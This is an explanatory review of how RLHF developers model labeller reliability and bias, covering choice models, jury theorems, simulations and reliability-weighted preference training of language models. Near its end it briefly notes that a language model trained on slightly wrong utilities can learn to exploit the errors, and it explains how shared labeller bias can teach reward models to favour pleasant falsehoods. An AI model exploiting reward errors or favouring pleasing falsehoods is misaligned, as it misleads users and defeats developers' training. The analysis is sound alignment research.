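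Knowing which judgements came from the same person helps more. Yamagata and colleagues use this information to estimate reliability, but a developer can also use it to find differences in values. If people who pick the blunt answer once are especially likely to pick blunt answers again, the labellers include distinct groups that the win rate doesn't show. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of judgements by the same labeller to estimate how much people differ, then use that estimate to correct the fit, though only approximately.

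If every type of labeller judges every pair, the average utility gap between two options can be recovered exactly from the cases in which all the labellers agree. Suppose A is worth 1 more than B to four labellers and 10 less to a fifth. When all five agree, the log-odds that they chose A are the sum of their individual gaps, 4 − 10 = −6, and dividing by five gives the true average of −1.2. But only about one in 190 sets of five judgements is unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, a broad class of methods that train the language model directly on such data can find the right answer only by discarding every case of disagreement. Their alternative is to train a separate reward model for each individual or type, which costs more.

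Even with this information, the Boltzmann model estimates how strongly people feel from how rarely they choose against their own preference. Someone who loses 5 from A picks it once in about 150 comparisons, and someone who loses 10 picks it once in about 22,000. If both also misclick 1% of the time, the model estimates their losses as 4.1 and 4.6. Comparisons can therefore show fairly well what each person wants, but they are a poor measure of how strongly they want it.

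A developer might settle for knowing where labellers disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that estimates a range of utilities for each answer instead of a single number. They tried it on a dataset in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the model data on which was which. In one version of the method, the answers explained 53% of the variation in utility, compared with 89% for the helpfulness comparisons alone and 77% for the harmlessness ones, so the method detected a real conflict. But Shirali and colleagues prove that standard estimators can't in general determine the spread of utility gaps from anonymous comparisons, so the estimated ranges depend partly on the assumed shape of the distribution. A wide range may also reflect carelessness rather than a difference in values.

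### Mistakes that labellers share

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 gives conditions under which many fallible people can make up for one another's mistakes. Suppose one of two answers is correct and each labeller independently picks it with the same probability, above one half. The majority is then right more often as the group grows, and its error rate approaches zero. If each labeller is right 60% of the time, a majority of eleven is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) explain in their encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* that both of the theorem's conclusions are controversial, and that theorems with other premises allow even very large groups to remain fallible.

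Correlation between errors has a large effect. If the errors of any two labellers have a correlation of ρ, averaging n judgements reduces the noise only as much as this number of independent judgements would:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, ten labellers are worth 5.3 independent ones, a hundred are worth 9.2 and a thousand are worth 9.9. However many labellers there are, they are never worth more than ten independent ones.

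A bias that all labellers share doesn't shrink with more labellers. Suppose an accurate answer is better than a false one by 1, but the false answer is so pleasant to read that every labeller overrates it by 1.5. Each labeller then rates the false answer 0.5 higher and picks the accurate one 38% of the time. A majority of 101 such labellers picks the accurate answer less than 1% of the time, far less often than a single labeller does. A misunderstanding about one pair of answers may have little effect when a reward model learns from thousands of other pairs. But if labellers overrate pleasant writing throughout the data, the reward model will learn to overrate it too.

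In a 2016 working paper, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the theorem's two premises, independence and competence, are in basic tension. For example, when labellers judge a single pair with a misleading answer, their errors may well be independent, but most labellers will be wrong, so competence fails. Over many pairs, they may be right more often than not, but their errors cluster on the misleading pairs, so independence fails.

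Estimating reliability can make matters worse. Suppose one more labeller checks the facts, sees the true gap of 1 and has log-odds of 1 for the accurate answer, while everyone else has −0.5. The ratio is −2, so if the others get a β of 1, the fact-checker gets −2. The algorithm then treats each of the fact-checker's choices as strong evidence for the opposite answer. The same thing happened to the three labellers who liked gentle answers, but here the minority is right.

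Labellers who make the same mistakes can also appear more accurate than they are. Suppose two labellers follow the same bad rule of thumb, always give the same verdict and are right 60% of the time. A third works independently and is right 90% of the time. Each of the first two agrees with the third on 58% of items. A method that assumes independent errors, such as the simple version of Dawid–Skene, would estimate that the first two are always right and the third is right only 58% of the time.

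All of this assumes that there is an objectively correct answer. In a handbook chapter, Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems. It is plausible when labellers check a date or a calculation. If they are choosing between two poems, a larger group gives a better estimate of what people like, but it can get closer to a correct answer only if there is one.

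### Separating values from irrationality

In the example of the pleasant falsehood, we assumed that labellers value accuracy. A developer who sees only their choices could just as well infer that they value pleasant writing more. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They explain behaviour with a reward function, which represents what a person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. For any reward function, some planner would produce exactly the behaviour observed, so even knowing how a person would act in every situation doesn't settle what they want.

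Scientists often face many theories that fit the data and choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Since any explanation that fits allows one to compute the behaviour, none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum:

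- The person wants precisely what they do, and acts on it perfectly.
- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do and fails every time.

Each requires only a description of the behaviour and a few more lines of code. Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image of about the same length, in which both the wants and the planner are reversed. A special case is the reversed ranking that fits equally well when every β changes sign.

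Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that they only argue, and don't prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones. The sensible explanation would have to record how strongly each bias acts, including, for instance, why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The result also depends on the programming language used to measure length, though they give good reasons to think it holds for any ordinary one.

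People do recognise each other's mistakes and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and we can't get them from observing behaviour alone. The Boltzmann model with a positive β is one example. We would still need such an assumption if we asked people about their values, because their answers shift with trivial things like the order of the questions.

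Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn biases from data using two assumptions. The first is that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. For the second, they tested two alternatives, either that the person acts close to optimally or that the researcher already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

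They simulated agents that moved around a grid with rewarding and harmful squares. Some agents were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others misjudged the risk of slipping. A neural network learned how the agents planned and inferred which squares they valued. The researchers then measured how much true reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred values.

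| Treatment of the agents' biases | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume optimal behaviour | 67.0% |
| Assume the Boltzmann model | 79.7% |
| Learn biases, with some wants known | 89.5% |
| Learn biases, starting from optimal behaviour | 86.4% |
| Learn biases, without that start | 2.6% |

Learning the biases helped only under the second assumption. The last row agrees well with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because without any push towards sensible explanations, the network found values that were almost useless. The neural network was also an imperfect planner. For agents without biases, an exact planning model reached 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network that was given some of the wants. Shah and colleagues, who tested no real people, therefore recommend combining learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

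In RLHF, a set of comparisons with known answers plays the same role as knowing some of the wants. These comparisons can reveal a shared bias only if they include the kind of pair the bias affects, such as a pleasant falsehood against a plain truth. The developer therefore needs some idea of what the bias might be, and a correct answer that doesn't come from the same labellers.

No model of human choice will be perfect, so it matters how much its errors affect the inferred utilities. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this for people who demonstrate a task rather than compare answers. It proves that, in the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. But the proof relies on a contrived person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions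 that the researcher happened to record.

The second result is more encouraging. It requires that the probability of an action respond smoothly to the reward, in a precise sense called strong log-concavity. The intuition is that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

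where c measures how sharply the probabilities respond to the reward. A better model of the person then guarantees a tighter limit on the error. In a game in which players land a spacecraft, Hong and colleagues gathered demonstrations from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. As the researchers moved their model from perfect play towards the way these people really played, the error in the inferred landing site fell steadily.

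This supports the idea that modelling labellers more accurately leads to better utilities, with two qualifications. First, the guarantee is very weak where people choose almost unanimously. If we apply the formula to a single comparison under the Boltzmann model, the factor 2/c is about 10 when utility gaps can't exceed 1, but about 44,000 when they can reach 10. Second, Hong and colleagues assume the true reward is identifiable, and the divergence in their formula compares people's choices with the model's predictions at that true reward. In the pleasant falsehood example, the Boltzmann model reproduces the labellers' choices perfectly by giving the false answer the higher utility. At the true utilities, it predicts that they pick the accurate answer 73% of the time, but they do so 38% of the time. A developer who doesn't already know the true utilities can't see this difference.

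## What simulations with artificial labellers show

In a simulation, researchers choose the labellers' utilities and mistakes, so they can measure how far an estimate is from the truth. With real people, they can't check an inferred utility against the true one. They could compare what people report wanting with what an algorithm infers from their behaviour. But Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* that if researchers are wrong about which biases affect those reports, they will be wrong about what people want and won't find out. The drawback of simulations is that artificial labellers make only the kinds of mistake that someone programmed.

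### Estimating reliability

In 2021, Yamagata and colleagues simulated eight labellers who commented on a program learning to play a small version of Pac-Man. The program gained 500 points for eating all the pellets and lost 500 if a ghost caught it. Each labeller marked about one move in five as right or wrong. The researchers generated these verdicts using another program they had already trained to play. The worst labeller was right 20% of the time and the best 90%.

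The learning program didn't know these figures. It estimated them by expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps much as the Dawid–Skene method does.

1. For a given move in a given position, compute the probability that it is the best move, using the program's own experience of the game and the labeller's verdicts so far.
2. Given that probability, recompute the share of the labeller's verdicts that were correct.

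Suppose a labeller has called a move right three times and wrong once, and the program currently assigns an 80% probability to that move being the best. The new estimate of the labeller's reliability is (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1)/4, or 65%. The program then averages these estimates over the positions it encounters. All eight estimates converged on the true values.

The program weights each verdict by the labeller's reliability, C. If a labeller calls a move right, the odds that it is better than another move are multiplied by C/(1 − C). For a labeller who is right 80% of the time, that factor is 4. For one who is right 20% of the time, it is ¼, so the verdict is equally strong evidence that the move is worse. A labeller who is right 50% of the time provides no information, because the factor is 1. When the researchers tested labellers one at a time, those at 20% and 80% produced very similar results.

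The program learned more slowly when it assumed that every labeller was 80% reliable than when it estimated their reliability. In the tests with a single labeller, assuming a wrong value severely reduced performance, because the errors compound with every verdict. If a labeller is right 20% of the time and the program assumes 80%, the formula multiplies the odds by 4 after each verdict when it should divide them by 4, leaving them wrong by a further factor of 16 each time.

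The game's score made the estimation easier than it would be in most RLHF. As the program gained experience, it learned which moves led to points, so it could partly check the labellers' judgments against what it had learned. It could discover that a labeller was usually wrong even if most of them were. A reward model trained on comparisons alone has no such check, so it faces the sign problem, in which reversing the sign of every β and every utility fits the choices equally well.

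Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, tested an algorithm on that problem. They trained a shared reward model together with a number between −1 and 1 for each labeller, which plays the role of β. Their artificial labellers had a true β of 1 (reliable), 0 (guessing) or −1 (inverted). In one set of tests, each of four labellers judged 256 pairs that no one else saw. The researchers ran each mixture of labellers 200 times and counted how often the learned reward had a correlation above 0.5 with the true reward, which they defined as pointing in the right direction.

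| Labellers | Right direction, starting from zero reward | Right direction, starting from a large random reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 inverted | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 inverted | 0% | 62.5% |

When the algorithm starts with zero reward and equal trust in all labellers, its first step is close to ordinary pooling, so the larger group sets the direction. Later steps raise trust in labellers who agree with that direction and lower trust in the rest. A large random starting reward can set the direction before any labeller has an influence. An ordinary neural network's starting values are small enough to avoid most of this problem. At about that scale, at least 92% of runs still gave the right result whenever reliable labellers were in the majority.

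With ten labellers, the researchers tried all 66 possible mixtures of the three types. The algorithm found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable labellers outnumbered inverted ones, did little better than chance when the numbers were equal, and usually chose the wrong direction when inverted labellers were more numerous. Because reliable and inverted labellers had βs of the same size, these tests don't show whether most labellers must be better than chance for the algorithm to work, or whether a positive average β is enough.

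Hosseini and colleagues then used the method to train simulated robots from comparisons of their movements. In one task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole, and one of four labellers gave inverted answers. With the new method, the arm succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with about 100% for an arm trained on the true reward. Standard training, which gives all labellers equal weight, almost never succeeded. A method that filters out suspicious comparisons without tracking who made them succeeded about half as often as the new method. When the fourth labeller guessed instead, the differences were much smaller.

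In a walking task with five labellers, replacing a labeller who guessed with one who gave inverted answers usually improved the results when comparisons were scarce. With two reliable labellers and three who guessed, the robot scored 263 after 500 comparisons. It scored 533 when one of the three gave inverted answers instead. The labeller has to invert answers consistently for this to help. In a separate test, the algorithm gave little weight to a labeller who reversed only some answers at random, because those answers carried less information.

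These robots did better on the true reward, so the tests support the claim that better utilities lead to better behaviour, as well as the claim that reliabilities can be recovered. But the researchers decided that the fourth labeller was inverted, and the algorithm would treat a person who sincerely held the opposite preferences the same way.

### Getting the labeller wrong

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) simulated people who gave feedback on routes through a grid of coloured squares. An algorithm used this feedback to estimate how much the person valued each colour. Setting β too high, which assumes that people are more reliable than they are, did much more damage than setting it too low.

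A labeller with a β of 0.2 picks the worse of two options that differ by 1 in utility 45% of the time. Under the true utilities, that choice has a probability of 27% if the algorithm assumes a β of 1, but less than 1% if it assumes a β of 5, so a single mistake almost rules out the true utilities. An algorithm that assumes too low a β learns more slowly and stays less certain, but it can recover with more answers. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side.

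A single labeller's β merely sets the unit of utility, but only if the utilities can grow or shrink to compensate. Here the algorithm had to choose among 1,000 candidate reward functions fixed in advance, so it could not simply rescale them.

To estimate β, the researchers gave each simulated person four known reward functions to pursue and collected five pieces of feedback on each. With the fitted β, the algorithm did nearly as well as with the true value. This is an easier problem than the one Yamagata and colleagues tackled in 2024, because the feedback can be checked against known rewards.

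The study also included simulated people whose behaviour did not follow the Boltzmann model. Some were short-sighted, others cared mostly about the most intense moment of an experience, and others were too optimistic or pessimistic about risks. When they demonstrated routes, fitting β reduced the harm from short-sightedness and from the focus on intense moments, but made no difference for optimism or pessimism. Fitting β often still did much worse than knowing the actual bias. With extreme short-sightedness, the Boltzmann model could match the behaviour almost perfectly, but nearly every candidate reward function matched it equally well, so the algorithm could not identify the true one.

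A test with seven real people gave similar results. The researchers told them which reward to pursue, and each person both compared routes and steered through the grid with controls that sometimes slipped. Fitting β helped with the steering, where people made many mistakes. It made little difference for comparisons, the kind of feedback RLHF uses, because people answered almost perfectly. But routes with a known scoring rule are much easier to compare than two long chatbot answers.

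Chan and colleagues asked what an algorithm could learn from biased people if it knew exactly how they were biased. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and random error, in small artificial decision problems. For seven of the eight, some degree of irrationality revealed more about what the person wanted than perfectly rational behaviour did.

Rational people with different wants often behave the same way. In one example, a person on a grid can walk to a small nearby reward or take a detour around a hole to a larger one. A rational person always takes the detour, whether the small reward is worth 1 or nothing. A short-sighted person takes the small reward if it is worth anything, so their behaviour shows whether they value it.

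The researchers found the same effect in a driving simulator, where the algorithm had to work out which of four reward functions a driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whichever reward function they had, so the algorithm learned almost nothing. A driver who planned three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them. Watching that driver removed about half of the algorithm's uncertainty.

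The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the algorithm assume the Boltzmann model instead, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person who walks to the nearer reward seems to prefer it to a larger one they never considered. The algorithm often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. So a rough psychological theory of labellers' mistakes may be more useful than a precise estimate of β, at least when the mistakes are systematic.

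### Why a noisier labeller can teach more

If a developer can estimate labellers' reliability, asking the most reliable ones is the best way to find out which option is better, but not always how much better it is. A labeller who never errs will pick the better option whether the gap is small or large, while one who sometimes errs will do so more often when the gap is small, so the developer can use the error rate to estimate the size of the gap.

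We can calculate how much a comparison tells us. Let d be the utility gap and p the probability of picking the better option. In the Boltzmann model, p rises at a rate of βp(1 − p) as the gap grows. We observe only individual choices, whose variance is p(1 − p). The standard measure of information, called Fisher information, is the square of the first quantity divided by the second:

information about d = [βp(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = β²p(1 − p)

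A larger β raises the first factor, because the choices respond more strongly to the gap. But it also pushes p towards 1, which shrinks p(1 − p). For a gap of 1, the result is as follows:

| β | Chance of picking the better option | Information about the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 |

With 100 judgements, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.23 for a labeller with a β of 1 and 0.15 for one with a β of 2.4. A labeller with a β of 10 will almost certainly pick the better option all 100 times. Those judgements show which option is better, but they fit a gap of 3 just as well as a gap of 1.

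The most informative labeller has a β of about 2.4 divided by the gap, so a gap of 0.1 gives a β of about 24. Whatever the gap, this labeller picks the better option about 92% of the time.

In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a method for choosing labellers. Their algorithm estimates how much people value three features of a restaurant: how clean it is, how spicy the food is and whether it caters for vegans. It starts by treating all weights between −10 and 10 as equally likely. At each step it receives a random pair of restaurants, calculates which labeller's answer is expected to improve its estimates the most, and asks that labeller.

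The researchers simulated 21 labellers with βs evenly spaced from 0 to 4, let the algorithm ask 100 questions, and repeated the experiment 100 times. The algorithm learned the weights more accurately than if it had always asked the most reliable labeller, always asked one with a β of 1, or picked labellers at random. It began with reliable labellers, who quickly showed which features people liked or disliked, and moved to noisier ones as it estimated how much each feature mattered.

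Even the noisier labellers here can be very accurate, because two restaurants often differ by 20 or more in utility. Cleanliness and spiciness run from 1 to 10, and the weights can be as large as 10. With a gap of 24, a labeller with a β of only 0.2 picks the better restaurant 99% of the time. Most of these labellers were so accurate that their choices revealed little about the size of the gaps, which is when it helps to ask someone less accurate.

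RLHF labellers are probably not accurate enough for noisier labellers to be more informative on a typical pair. That would require them to be right more than 92% of the time, and the disagreement rates in early RLHF projects would fit labellers who are right 75% to 87% of the time, if they share utilities and all pairs are equally hard. Noisier labellers might still be useful on easy pairs, where nearly everyone picks the same answer. Barnett and colleagues also assume that the algorithm knows every labeller's β from the start and that all mistakes follow the Boltzmann model. If people err for another reason, their error rate no longer measures the difference in utility between the two answers.

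### Deciding when and whom to ask

Asking questions takes time that could go to something else. In the final version of their paper, published in 2026, Freedman and colleagues describe this trade-off as a hidden utility bandit. In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs, such as slot machines. In the hidden version, the algorithm sees which item it gets but not how much the item is worth. To find out, it must use a turn to ask a labeller to compare two items.

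The main example is the toy problem in which professors judge which research papers are relevant. The algorithm recommends conferences to a student, and each conference offers a different mix of application, benchmark and theory papers. Of the three professors, one guesses (β = 0), one does barely better than guessing (β = 0.01) and one is almost always right (β = 50).

Knowing how the three kinds of paper rank isn't enough to find the best conference. Suppose benchmark papers are worth 5 and theory papers 1. One conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, while another has 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers. If application papers are worth 8, the first conference is better, by 6.6 to 5.6. If they are worth 6, the second is better, by 5.2 to 5.0. The professor with a β of 50 would give the same answers in both cases.

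The researchers' method, active teacher selection, tracks the probability of different utilities and mixes of papers. Before each turn, it simulates many possible sequences of recommendations and questions and takes the action that leads to the highest expected total. They compared it with choosing every action at random, and with simpler procedures that explored at random for 50, 100 or 200 turns and then always recommended whichever conference looked best. They ran each method 25 times, for 1,000 turns per run, on each of 20 versions of the problem.

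Active selection earned the most reward and learned the utilities most accurately. The simpler procedures also came to favour the best conference, and those that explored for longer did so about as often as active selection, but they used more turns for learning and earned less reward.

The comparison of learned utilities was rather one-sided, though. The simpler procedures relied entirely on the professor with a β of 0.01, so to estimate a gap they had to multiply the log-odds of that professor's answers by 100. If the professor happened to prefer one kind of paper in 17 of 30 comparisons, the formula would give a gap of 27 before rescaling, although the largest true gap in the example is 7. Freedman and colleagues chose this professor as the middle one of the three and intended the procedure to represent current RLHF, but the professor picks the better paper only 50.25% of the time when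 the gap is 1, and RLHF labellers do far better than that.

A fairer test compared two versions of active selection. One chose which professor to ask, while the other could decide only when to ask and got a random professor. The first earned more, and the second typically failed to identify the best conference. This shows the value of knowing who is reliable, but the case is extreme because two of the three professors know almost nothing.

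The task provides little evidence that noisy labellers are useful. Freedman and colleagues point out that the professor with a β of 0.01 can sometimes be more informative than the one with a β of 50, and the formula implies this too. But estimating a gap with a standard error of 1 would take about 40,000 answers from the noisier professor, and the experiment had only 1,000 turns. The gains therefore probably came from asking the accurate professor. A professor with a β of 1 would have been much more useful for measuring gaps, since they would prefer application papers to benchmark papers 95% of the time if the gap were 3 and 73% of the time if it were 1.

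In these experiments the algorithm knew each professor's β. When the βs are unknown, Freedman and colleagues suggest estimating their ratios from the labellers' log-odds on a shared pair. They tested this with two labellers whose true βs were 0.01 and 1, setting the larger estimate to 1. The mean squared error over 100 simulations was 0.061, which they consider accurate. But the typical error is therefore about 0.25, or 25 times the smaller β. Such estimates are good enough to tell a good labeller from one who nearly guesses, but not to establish that one is a hundred times as reliable as the other.

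The method can also weigh labellers' accuracy against their cost. In a simulated COVID-19 vaccine trial, the "labellers" were a symptom survey, an antigen test and a PCR test, with the more accurate tests costing more. Active selection found the best vaccine with relatively few tests. A strategy that never tested anyone scored slightly higher during the trial because it avoided the cost of testing, but it didn't identify the best vaccine.

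### When reliability depends on the subject

A labeller who is good at judging legal answers may be poor at judging advice on music. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each labeller a separate β for each subject and choose the labeller and the pair of answers together. They use the simple reward model that adds up an answer's weighted features. If z is the list of differences between two answers' features, one comparison contributes

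β²p(1 − p)zzᵀ

to the information about the weights. The first part is the formula for a single gap, and zzᵀ, a table of the products of the feature differences, shows which weights the comparison helps to determine. The algorithm picks the pair and the labeller that most increase the determinant of the total, which shrinks the region of weights that remain plausible. It avoids asking the same kind of question repeatedly, because that would leave other weights uncertain.

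Liu and colleagues prove that the most reliable labeller isn't always the most informative. They conclude, for example, that legal questions should not go only to lawyers and judges. This follows only if the other labellers' mistakes are random and the lawyers are so accurate that their answers reveal little about the size of the gaps. If people without legal training tend to choose the same plausible but false answer, asking them will bias the weights.

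In a simulation with 20 labellers and five subjects, the algorithm chose 1,000 comparisons from 10,000 candidates. The researchers measured the average distance between the estimated and true weights.

| What the algorithm chose | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Pairs and labellers | 1.25 |
| Pairs only | 1.48 |
| Labellers only | 2.16 |
| Neither | 3.30 |

Choosing labellers helped, but choosing pairs helped more. All the errors are large, since setting every weight to zero would have given an error of only 1.12 by the same measure. The estimates were still useful for choosing actions, which depends more on the relative sizes of the weights than on their overall size. Here too, the algorithm that chose both pairs and labellers came closest to the best possible result.

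The algorithm still worked well when the researchers gave it βs that were too high by random amounts, but they used the wrong values only to decide whom and what to ask. The test shows that mistakes in choosing labellers do limited damage. It doesn't show whether the utilities stay accurate if the algorithm also misinterprets the answers.

Liu and colleagues also tried the method on 42,306 real comparisons from PRISM. They sorted the labellers into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, then estimated the βs and the reward weights together from the data. To fix the scale, they set every group's β to 1 on one topic. Fixing a single β would have been enough, so their choice also assumes that all groups are equally reliable on that topic.

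With a budget of 5,000 comparisons, choosing both pairs and labellers gave the best predictions of which answers people preferred in the rest of the data. The researchers then used each reward model to pick the best of two to four existing answers to a question. In one version of this test, the picked answers had an average human rating of 69.7 when the method chose both pairs and labellers, 69.3 when it chose only labellers, 68.4 when it chose only pairs, and 68.7 when both were random. Unlike in the simulation, choosing labellers helped and choosing pairs alone did not. The one-point improvement over random choice is statistically significant but small. It also shows only that the method predicts ratings better, and ratings may contain mistakes that many labellers share.

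### How much depends on the artificial labellers

In most of these simulations, the researchers used the same formula to generate the labellers' choices and to interpret them. This does test the algorithm, because joint estimation can get stuck on wrong values. Hosseini and colleagues found that a poor starting point often reversed the reward even when three of the four labellers were reliable. But it can't show whether people follow the formula. The results therefore support the second and third steps of the argument, that developers can recover reliabilities and use them to get better utilities. This support is limited to labellers who share one utility function, make independent random errors and keep the same β throughout, or at least within a subject.

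The results are much less encouraging when the simulated labellers violated the model's assumptions. In the study by Ghosal and colleagues, fitting β didn't help when the simulated person was optimistic, and in the one by Chan and colleagues, assuming the Boltzmann model could be worse than learning nothing. Both studies gave each simulated person a single bias and mostly used demonstrations, so we can't infer from them how much a shared bias would damage a reward model trained on comparisons by many labellers. A simulation could test this by giving most labellers the same tendency to prefer pleasant falsehoods and comparing joint estimation with pooling.

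All of these studies also assume that labellers want the same thing. This assumption matters more when an algorithm selects which labellers to query, because its early estimates affect what data it collects later. If it assigns a low β to people who disagree with the majority and then stops querying them, it collects few answers that could correct the estimate. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimated reliability could correlate with education or cultural background, so that an algorithm would systematically query some groups less often. They suggest checking the estimates for such patterns and limiting how unevenly an algorithm distributes its queries.

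## What happens when language models are trained with estimated reliabilities

Language models add two difficulties that most simulations leave out. Real labellers may not follow the Boltzmann model, and a language model trained on slightly wrong utilities can learn to exploit the errors. Few experiments have tested estimated reliabilities on language models. In those experiments, the models trained to write answers were small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, and researchers usually had another AI model judge whether the answers had improved.

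### Weighting labels by estimated reliability

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on real labels. Its main dataset, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons of how helpful two chatbot answers are. The 227 labellers, some of them experts in a field, made 41,844 judgements, four per comparison and about 184 per labeller.

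The method begins with the Dawid–Skene procedure, using three categories: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. A labeller's reliability is the average of their success rates in the three categories, so someone who guesses scores about 0.33. The average reliability on MultiPref was 0.646, and most labellers scored between 0.5 and 0.8. A few scored below 0.4, but most of them had judged very few pairs, so their estimates were rough.

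A score as low as 0.646 can come from labellers who seldom prefer the worse answer. Suppose that when one answer is better, a labeller picks it 80% of the time, calls a tie 10% of the time and picks the worse answer 10% of the time. When the answers are equally good, the labeller calls a tie only 20% of the time and otherwise picks one at random. This labeller's score is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3, or 0.6.

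Huang and colleagues then give each pair its most probable category, drop the ties, and train a language model on the rest. They use direct preference optimisation and two of its variants, IPO and SimPO. They multiply each pair's contribution to the training loss by

weight = ½(1 + tanh(s/λ))

where s is 1 if everyone who picked a side agrees and 0 if the votes are evenly split, with reliable labellers' votes counting for more. With λ = 1, the value in the main tests, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split one gets 0.5. If four equally reliable labellers split three to one, the weight is 0.59.

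The results were measured on two benchmarks: AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 open-ended requests, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult ones. In both, an AI judge compares the model's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Model, dataset and method | Benchmark | Before training | Standard training | With reliabilities |
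|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MultiPref, direct preference optimisation | AlpacaEval | 30.28 | 35.55 | 38.30 |
| | Arena-Hard | 36.90 | 43.70 | 46.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiPref, direct preference optimisation | AlpacaEval | 49.12 | 50.82 | 51.95 |
| | Arena-Hard | 74.40 | 78.20 | 77.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiPref, SimPO | AlpacaEval | 49.12 | 73.09 | 80.05 |
| | Arena-Hard | 74.40 | 82.80 | 85.20 |
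| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2, SimPO | AlpacaEval | 30.28 | 28.62 | 40.32 |
| | Arena-Hard | 36.90 | 6.10 | 26.10 |

Two models, two datasets, three training methods and three scores (the third is AlpacaEval without the length correction) give 36 comparisons between standard training and the new method. The new method scored higher in 32 and lower in four. Only 15 of the 32 improvements were statistically significant, and ten of those were with SimPO. SimPO was unstable on the second dataset, HelpSteer2, where standard training made both models much worse. The new method made up part of this loss, but both models still scored lower on Arena-Hard than they had before training on HelpSteer2.

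*RE-PO* (2025) combines the two stages. It alternates between estimating how likely each label is to be correct and updating the language model, so that doubtful labels have less influence.

### How much of the gain comes from reliability

Huang and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately, using Llama-3-8B and direct preference optimisation on MultiPref.

| Version | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
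|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 35.55 | 43.70 |
| Removing labels given with low confidence | 36.08 | 45.20 |
| Weighting pairs by agreement only | 35.77 | 42.50 |
| Estimating the categories only | 37.48 | 45.40 |
| Full method | 38.30 | 46.60 |

Weighting alone produced almost no gain, so most of the improvement came from estimating the categories. But this step also removes many contested pairs from training, because it classifies 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote. This left 7,424 pairs for the new method, compared with 9,177 for standard training. Huang and colleagues present shorter training times as a further advantage, but the time per epoch fell by 19%, the same as the number of pairs.

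The number of ties can rise even if all labellers are equally reliable. Suppose four labellers all have the success rates in the earlier example, and the three categories are equally common. Two labellers pick answer A, one picks B and one calls a tie. A simple vote would choose A. Under the Dawid–Skene model, the probability of these votes is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0064 if A is better, 0.0008 if B is better and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.0128 if they are equal. The probability of a tie is therefore 64%, so the method drops the pair. This happens because labellers in general avoid calling ties, and it doesn't depend on who gave which vote.

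To isolate how much it helps to know which labellers are reliable, we would need a model trained after dropping the same number of pairs by a simple rule, such as removing those with the most evenly split votes. The confidence filter comes closest, but it is a weak substitute. It removed only 1,712 of the 41,844 labels, those whose labellers had said they weren't confident or were guessing. It still produced about half of the full method's gain on Arena-Hard.

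HelpSteer2 also gives reason to doubt that the improvement comes from knowing who is reliable. Its public version doesn't identify labellers, so Huang and colleagues used the position of each judgement in the list as a stand-in, as if one person had made all the first judgements and another all the second. Most scores still improved. The researchers point out that the positions differ systematically, with some having higher average ratings or larger gaps between the two answers. But a position can have such a pattern without corresponding to a person. The share of ties on this dataset rose from 12% to 32%, so dropping contested pairs explains the improvement at least as well as knowing who is reliable.

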